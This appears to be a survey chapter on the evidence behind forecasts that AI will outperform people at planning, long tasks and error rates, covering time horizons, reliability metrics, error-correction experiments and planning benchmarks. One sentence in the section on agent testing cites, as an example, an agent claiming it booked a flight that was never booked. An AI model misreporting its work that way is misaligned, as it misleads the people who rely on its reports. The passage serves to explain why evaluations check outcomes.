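# Forecasts that AI will outperform humans at planning, sustained work and error rates, and the evidence behind them

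## What the forecasts claim and how the three abilities are measured

Forecasters of economy-wide automation expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over most paid work. Many base this forecast on three predicted abilities: planning better than people, staying on a task longer and making fewer mistakes. If AI systems with these abilities also cost less than wages, any employer could get better work for less money.

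The forecasts are mostly about agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can take many actions towards a goal without a person prompting each one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter for economists, says that within a decade, agents that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little oversight may be at work across the economy. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as a kind of labour that does not tire, copies itself almost instantly and costs little to expand. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*, written for managers, similarly describes digital coworkers on duty around the clock. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, compares them to the ten most competent people one knows, merged into a single tireless worker paid less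 than the minimum wage.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, told CNN in December 2025 that AI manages tasks about twice as demanding every seven months or so, according to Antena 3's *„Nașul AI” avertizează că anul 2026 aduce un nou val de concedieri*, a Romanian report of the interview. He predicted that in a few years AI would complete software projects that last months, and that employers would then need very few people.

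That inference has at least four steps:

1. On tests, AI systems plan, persist and avoid errors better than people.
2. They do the same on real work.
3. Replacing a person with them is worthwhile for the employer, once the cost of instructing, checking and correcting them is on the bill.
4. Enough employers act on this, in enough occupations, to cut the economy's need for human labour.

Each step can fail even where the earlier ones hold. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, writes that most tests use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to verify. Office tasks depend on one another and involve dealing with other people. Their goals may also shift partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

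Automating a task may not be worthwhile even if an AI system usually does it well. METR (2026), a research organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, writes in a note on the limits of its own figures that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, because reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect. A job also consists of several tasks. In *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick gives the example of his own job as a professor, which combines teaching, research, student support and annual reports. An AI system that took over one of these would change how he spends his week without removing the job. However, AI does not strictly have to be better than people to replace them, because an employer may accept somewhat worse work at a tenth of the price.

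*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) points to psychological and sociological barriers to adopting AI across the economy, but allows for a large decline in the relative importance of human labour. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work. They think it highly plausible that running costs will fall until the work today's systems can do becomes a commodity, even if abilities stop improving. But they add that the effect on jobs depends on further assumptions, such as whether tasks that still need people become bottlenecks.

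### Planning, sustained work and error rate

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions, before or while acting, that reaches a goal under given constraints. Sustained work means completing a task made up of many dependent steps, which includes noticing and fixing one's own mistakes. An error rate is the share of attempts that go wrong, which is meaningless unless one knows whether an attempt is a single step or the whole task.

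METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, uses an example from mathematics to explain why the word "dependent" matters. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

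Research on human cognition also separates these abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on that research to list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system would need. It places planning among the executive functions, which support goal-directed behaviour, and distinguishes it from execution. Deciding which email to send, for example, is a different skill from writing it clearly. Sustained work is not one of the ten faculties, but it draws on several of them. It requires sustained attention, which keeps the focus on relevant information over time, prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out a planned action at the right moment, and some capacity to monitor one's own thinking, without which mistakes go unnoticed.

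Someone organising a two-day conference for 300 people can be strong at planning and weak at sustained work, or the reverse. One organiser draws up an excellent plan, with the hall booked before the invitations go out, no clashes in the timetable, and everything within budget. Two months later she has forgotten to chase the caterer, and she doesn't read a speaker's withdrawal email until the morning of the talk. Her colleague chases replies for four months and finds a replacement speaker within a day, but he booked a hall before he knew how many people were coming and scheduled the two most popular sessions at the same time.

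Error rate can vary independently of planning and sustained work. An organiser who gets one name in fifty wrong on 300 badges will hand out six faulty ones, which is a nuisance, but a wrong date on the invitation could leave the hall empty. Even a small error rate per step can be serious over a long task, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. A single percentage also doesn't show which kinds of error occurred. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists four kinds for customer-service agents: giving wrong information, breaking company policy, leaving a transaction unfinished and misreading what the customer wants.

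### What a test of an agent consists of

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines the basic terms for evaluating agents. A task is a problem with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is whatever scores the attempt. The outcome is the state of things when the trial ends, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

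Computer programs do much of the grading, so tests lean towards verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check quickly and automatically. A program can check whether a conference budget adds up, but finding out whether the audience thought the conference was worth two days of their time means asking them. METR notes that anything a program can grade can also serve as training material for AI models, which makes it hard to build such a test without overstating how the models will do elsewhere.

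A score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The same model may do better in one harness than in another. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for such a gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They would still test the whole system, because that is what people will use, but they want the human participants to have the same tools.

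### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run each task several times. They then report pass@k (the probability of succeeding at least once in k attempts), pass^k (the probability of succeeding in all k attempts), or both. The two are equal for a single attempt and diverge quickly as k grows. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three trials (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and an above 98% chance of succeeding in at least one.

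The customer-service test *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, together with a way to estimate both measures from n trials of a task, of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The tester averages the results over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of four trials, its pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. Its pass@2 is 100%, because any two of the four trials include a success.

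*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) describes pass@k as a measure of occasional success and pass^k as a measure of consistent success. Occasional success is enough when a reliable check can identify the attempt that worked, as automatic tests often can for computer code. Consistent success matters when the system gets only one attempt, as when it handles a customer's refund request.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) objects to tests that ignore variation between runs, because an average success rate cannot distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one. Suppose two agents each succeed on half of their trials across ten tasks. The first always solves the same five tasks and never the rest, while the second has an even chance on each task. The average chance of solving a task on all eight of eight attempts, called pass^8, is 50% for the steady agent and 0.4% for the erratic one. An employer could use the steady agent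 for the five tasks it solves and give the rest to a person, but would have to check every result from the erratic agent. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none.

### What a time horizon is

Much of the forecasting in later sections uses the time horizon, a measure devised by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it will complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To calculate it, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

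A ten-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours. People often mistake this for how long the AI runs, but the agent might finish in two hours, since according to METR agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that spends a whole weekend renaming files has shown nothing about its horizon, because the job splits into thousands of tiny independent tasks.

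An employer also cannot hand over every task shorter than ten hours, because a 50% horizon allows for many failures. At a given length, the agent may always complete some tasks and never complete others. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of tasks used to measure it, which for METR are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, which also complicates Hinton's inference. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to resolve.

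### Better than which people?

A human baseline is the time, success rate or quality that people of a stated skill reach on the same task. "Better than humans" means little without one. For the conference, the comparison could be with a random adult, a new freelance organiser, someone who has run the event for nine years and knows the hotel manager, or an events office where a second person checks every contract.

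Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what share of them the AI system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Google DeepMind's older Levels of AGI scale, as restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), uses skilled adults, with levels at their 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and a final level above all humans. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard still for artificial superintelligence (ASI), reserving the term for systems more capable than large organisations of people.

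Comparing AI with the general public suits a study of general intelligence, but it is of little use for a forecast about jobs, because the people who do a job such as auditing are trained for it.

METR bases its human task times on contracted professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but, like new hires, little or no background in the specific task. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, so a "two-hour task" may take much less time for the person whose job it is. A practised specialist is therefore a harder standard for AI to meet. A team that reviews its work is harder still to match on errors, since a colleague may catch a mistake before the work is delivered.

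Baselines can also be badly made. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found small samples, convenience samples, people and models taking different versions of a test, and no statement of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. The same details matter for any claim about work, so the following sections identify the group of people used in each comparison.

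### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study covers all four steps of the argument. Burnell and colleagues say that testing abilities separately helps explain failures but cannot replace trying a system on the work it is meant to do. Anthropic points out that monitoring a live system shows how it behaves with actual users, but that there is often no agreed right answer to grade it against.

Economic models have to make assumptions about what neither kind of test measures, so their predictions differ. According to *AI Behavioral Science*, models that count only what current AI can automate predict modest growth, while models in which AI investment also speeds up science predict a transformation.

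| Kind of evidence | What it is suited to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | What follows from stated assumptions, for example how errors accumulate over many steps | Whether real systems fit the assumptions |
| Controlled test | Whether a given model and harness can do a defined task, and how often | Whether the result carries over to messier work |
| Comparison with paid professionals | Whether the output on realistic tasks matches that of a stated kind of worker | The rest of the job: context, colleagues, later corrections |
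| Long-running trial | Whether an agent stays on course for days or weeks, and how it fails | How typical the outcome is, since repeating such a trial is expensive |
| Workplace record or trial | What happens to speed, quality and staffing in real organisations | For records without a control group, how much of the change is due to AI |
| Survey | When experts expect machines to do every task or occupation better and more cheaply than people | Whether the experts are right |
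| Economic model | How ability and price could affect jobs, wages and growth | Whether firms and workers behave as the model assumes |

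## Why small error rates matter in long tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will still fail most tasks of 100 dependent steps. The simplest model assumes that each step has the same probability p of going right, whatever happened before it, and that nobody repairs mistakes, so one wrong step ruins the whole task. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability p^n, which is 37% for p = 0.99 and n = 100.

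To find the longest task the agent can complete with probability s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with a 99% chance of completing each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. If its chance per step is 99.9%, that number rises to about 693. But if the whole task has to succeed 99% of the time, even the 99.9% agent can manage only about ten steps.

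| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same reliability. Requiring higher reliability sharply shortens the tasks it can complete, since at any given error rate, the task it completes half the time is about 69 times as long as the one it completes 99% of the time.

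### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord therefore measured task length in human working time, as METR does. His model gives each agent a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is the same however much it has already done. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay. If T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T50). An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

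The model also implies that the horizon at each success rate is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. For 80% success, the fraction is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. It falls to 0.15 for 90% success and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 8.7 minutes.

Measured 50% and 80% horizons are further apart than this. Ord's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. He considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise in the data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports 80% horizons that are a sixth to a quarter of the 50% ones. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours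 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

A low ratio means that success starts to drop on quite short tasks and then declines slowly. Variation between tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. The hard tasks pull its average success rate below 80% at about 40 minutes, while the easy ones keep it above 50% until about three hours. The ratio is then 0.22, even though the hazard rate is constant within each task. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote.

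Repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that a model's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if outcomes depended only on the model and the task's length.

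Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in a post titled *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He relied on another researcher's analysis of the same data, which used a Weibull curve. The curve's shape parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard rate stays constant and below 1 if it falls during a task. Every AI model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. Ord concluded that the further an agent gets into a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next stretch.

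That conclusion may be premature, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of the kind METR fits can always come from a mixture of constant hazard rates if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The same curve could also come from hazard rates that rise during each task. When Zhao simulated agents with constant hazard rates on tasks of varying difficulty, the Weibull fit still gave a k of about 0.53.

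Repeated runs contain some of the missing information, and in METR's runs Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. The older data gave some evidence against it for five leading models, but that finding depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao reports having checked. If the hazard rate really falls, supervisors have reason to trust an agent more when it is well into a task than when it has just started. If the pattern comes from variation between tasks, it is more useful for them to find out which tasks the agent can do.

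People's results on these tasks also don't fit a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the figure may combine results from people of different ability. The later Weibull analysis estimated k at about 0.37 for people. If people and AI had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

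### Testing execution without planning

These models give little information about how the error rate changes as an agent works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this by giving language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task supplied both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge needed (the dictionary), so any failure was one of execution.

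They first tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step.

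Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, either because the model's input was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. They made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers rose, and greater size did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a likely continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

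Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded getting the task right, or because they started each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Deleting the history also helped the models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, this would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. The two would be hard to tell apart on a short test, because both would get more than 99.8% of steps right. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may rank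 differently.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than most office work. The task has one correct plan, and because numbers can be added in any order, the single-turn version does not require the model to work in sequence. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider good results on their task necessary but not sufficient for success at long real-world tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including a simulation of online shopping.

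### Whether errors have to compound

In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, applied p^n to large language models (LLMs) on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. LeCun argued that if every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Sinha and colleagues point out that their formula for task length relies on similar assumptions of a constant, independent error rate and no self-correction.

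The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that errors are never corrected, which is doubtful. An agent that runs a program and sees an error message can change the program and try again. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that a newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes than an older GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out relevant information.

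Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and a check after each step catches and repairs 90% of these mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though the agent is no more accurate. A second check that catches 90% of the remaining mistakes would raise the length to about 6,900 steps. But if the second check misses the same mistakes as the first, it adds work and barely increases the length.

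Repair also has to be possible once someone notices the mistake. A conference organiser can correct a wrong date in a draft invitation, but after 300 people have received it, some may have booked their trains. Where repair is possible, it can be extremely effective. Computers lose and flip bits all the time, and people can treat them as almost perfectly reliable only because error correction fixes those errors.

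### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied error correction to a language model playing the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with more.

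Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, uses a separate agent for each move. The agent receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which the system passes to the next agent. No agent receives the full history, so a long record of earlier answers cannot make its answers less accurate.

For every move, the system asks the model for several answers and continues until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are wrong more often. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, requiring a lead of k votes selects the right move with this probability:

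p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Without voting, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a chance of making 1,048,575 correct moves in a row that is a decimal with more than 450 zeros after the point. If voting on each move continues until one option leads by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the number of moves.

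MAKER ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and got every move right. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve this puzzle. They chose it to test whether a process built from unreliable language models could run for that long.

The method requires a task that can be split into separate steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, an agent needs only the position of the disks and the last move from the task's history, and each move is small enough for two answers to be identical. If an agent had to make ten moves at once, two answers would match only if all ten moves were the same, and the expected cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on their addition task did little to extend the length a model could manage.

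The method also needs a reliable way to check each step. Voting provides one only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so a mistake it makes consistently will win the vote. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in two separate runs, which is why voting worked so well. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds to settle. When the system tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if the errors were independent.

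Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy, so the experiment did not test planning. They have begun to let agents vote on how to divide a problem and report promising results on multiplying large numbers. Much office work is harder to divide. Several agents could check the sums in a conference budget line by line, but they might also all agree to book a hall for 300 people and learn only months later, when 500 have registered, that they booked too early.

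### From usually succeeding to almost always succeeding

Under the p^n model, very small gains in accuracy can double the length of task an agent can complete. An agent needs 99.31% accuracy per step for an even chance of completing 100 steps, 99.65% for 200 and 99.83% for 400. Each doubling requires about half the gain of the previous one. Scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling, which is the illusion referred to in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper.

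AI reaches high reliability on tasks of a given length much later than it reaches 50% reliability. Ord calculated the delay by assuming a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon that doubles every seven months, the pace METR had measured at the time. The 80% horizon would reach a given length about one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about two years after it and the 99% horizon about four. Faster doubling would shorten these delays in proportion.

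The delay could also be longer, because results on short and medium-length tasks don't show how rare failures are on very short ones. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, its 99% horizon is about half a minute, compared with nearly nine minutes under a constant hazard rate. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, but that would not show how long the 99% horizon is now.

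## Controlled tests of planning

The word-adding test and the million-move puzzle gave models the strategy and measured how well they carried it out. A planning test gives the model a situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the model has to work out the sequence of actions itself. Specialised search programs have long outplanned people in closed domains such as chess, so the question here is whether general models, which aren't built for a particular domain, can do the same.

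### A planning problem with three blocks

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The initial state is a list of facts that are true at the start. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

Blocksworld is the standard small example of a planning problem. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is next to them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

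| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | Hand empty, C on A, nothing on C | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| Put C on the table | Hand holds C | All three blocks on the table |
| Pick up B | Hand empty, B on the table, nothing on B | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| Stack B on C | Hand holds B, nothing on C | B on C; A on the table |
| Pick up A | Hand empty, A on the table, nothing on A | Hand holds A; B on C |
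| Stack A on B | Hand holds A, nothing on B | A on B, B on C |

The puzzle requires a little foresight. Once all three blocks are on the table, putting A on B would achieve half the goal, but the hand would then have to take A off again to move B onto C.

A program can check any proposed plan. It starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, confirms that the preconditions are true and applies the effects. The plan is invalid if a precondition is false or the goal isn't met after the last action. Most of the researchers below use a checker called VAL. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) describes a puzzle with the same starting position that takes only two moves. The model Gemma 4 26B failed on its first action because it used the move for picking up a block from the table, and the block it chose wasn't on the table.

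### PlanBench and disguised names

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022) to test language models on planning problems described in plain words. GPT-4 did best in their early trials but failed most of the Blocksworld test cases. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a human baseline, for which the group gave 50 people one problem each, drawn at random from the 500 used for the models. The participants saw the same description and an example, and earned a bonus for a valid plan. Most of them found one, usually the shortest possible.

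The group also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic but gives the actions and facts unrelated names. Models that had done passably on the original solved at most a few percent of these problems. By 2024 the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of the undisguised problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) attributes Llama's poor results on the disguised ones to "approximate retrieval", which means recalling something similar from training instead of working out a plan. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because people would probably also find the puzzle harder with misleading names, but such a steep drop is hard to explain if the model was following the rules it had been given.

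OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, recovered part of the loss in September 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1 solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. These problems had three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. The same researchers found that the gains were not general or robust when they tested o1 on longer problems and on problems with no solution.

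Later results on Blocksworld and similar problems seem to conflict. Armony and colleagues, who have updated their study with newer models, found that plans ran for an average of only 3.55 actions before breaking a rule, although the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule on the first action. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro consistently found plans close to the shortest possible, both in Blocksworld and in a version rewritten as an abstract graph. The figures from Armony and colleagues are averages over several models, domains and prompt formats, so they show how unreliable language models can be at planning in general, while the Gemini result is for one leading model.

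### Language models against planning programs

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much larger problems and compared them with LAMA, a strong planning program. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the problems were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Other domains involved delivering passengers by lift or making sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. LAMA had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

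An updated version of the study adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

Scorpion Maidu, a stronger planning program than LAMA, solved 234 problems, so Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat it too. Renaming doesn't affect planning programs, because they never use the meaning of a name. It reduced the number of problems GPT-5 solved by about a quarter, but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's total by only 6%, which suggests that the newest models depend much less on familiar words. Each model tried each problem only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved more Blocksworld problems with disguised names (28) than with ordinary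 ones (21).

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of problems overall, but they did well on different kinds. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, compared with LAMA's 15, but only 14 of the problems about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with LAMA's 34. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 500 steps.

Corrêa and colleagues stress that language models need orders of magnitude more computing resources than planning programs. A company that has already written its scheduling problem in PDDL would therefore do better to run a planning program. The study did not compare the models with people. But LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps, and few people could write a plan that long without a mistake, so leading models probably outperform unaided people on large problems of this kind.

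A model that solves more planning problems may not have improved equally at every part of planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave smaller open models 1,040 questions of eight types about planning problems. Using statistical analysis, they found two separate abilities. One is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is looking further ahead to judge whether a state can ever be reached and which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. For example, every successful plan for the three-block puzzle must at some point leave nothing on top of A.

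Larger models and longer written reasoning improved the step-by-step ability but hardly affected the other. The statistical model that best fitted the results multiplies the chances of success at each ability to get the chance of a correct answer, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. The largest models tested had only 27 billion parameters, so leading systems may not share this weakness.

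### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down as problems grow. They tested models on puzzles of gradually increasing size, including the Towers of Hanoi. Beyond a certain size, the models stopped solving the puzzles at all and wrote less reasoning. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

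*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to how the researchers graded the answers. A full solution for 15 disks lists 32,767 moves, which can exceed the longest answer a model can give. Even when the answer fits, small error rates compound over so many moves, so a grader that allows no corrections will fail most long answers.

The *Comment* also found a mistake in the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team marked the models wrong for not finding one.

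Shojaee and colleagues pointed out in their reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Neither objection explains that failure. They also gave models the algorithm for Checker Jumping, another puzzle that models are less likely to have memorised, and again it did not help.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports new runs of the two disputed puzzles and confirms that the original tests included unsolvable problems. Once the researchers removed these, models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs, which suggests that the set-up had caused much of the apparent collapse. On the Towers of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could give the solution in stages, so the limit on output was only part of the explanation. This is a weakness in execution more than in planning, because the strategy for the puzzle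 is well known. The plans of more than 500 steps that Corrêa and colleagues validated a few months later are also evidence against a general limit on solution length.

### Games with unknown rules

Unlike all these puzzles, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, does not give the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. To finish a level, the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

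The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of the ten solved completely. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the median person who finished a level took h actions and the AI system took a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. A system that took ten times as many actions as the median person would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and the first level of a five-level game contributes one fifteenth of the game's score. A system that finished only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as the median person, would score 6.7%.

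When the test was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. On the Standard harness, the only thing the model keeps between moves is the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, above its best Standard result.

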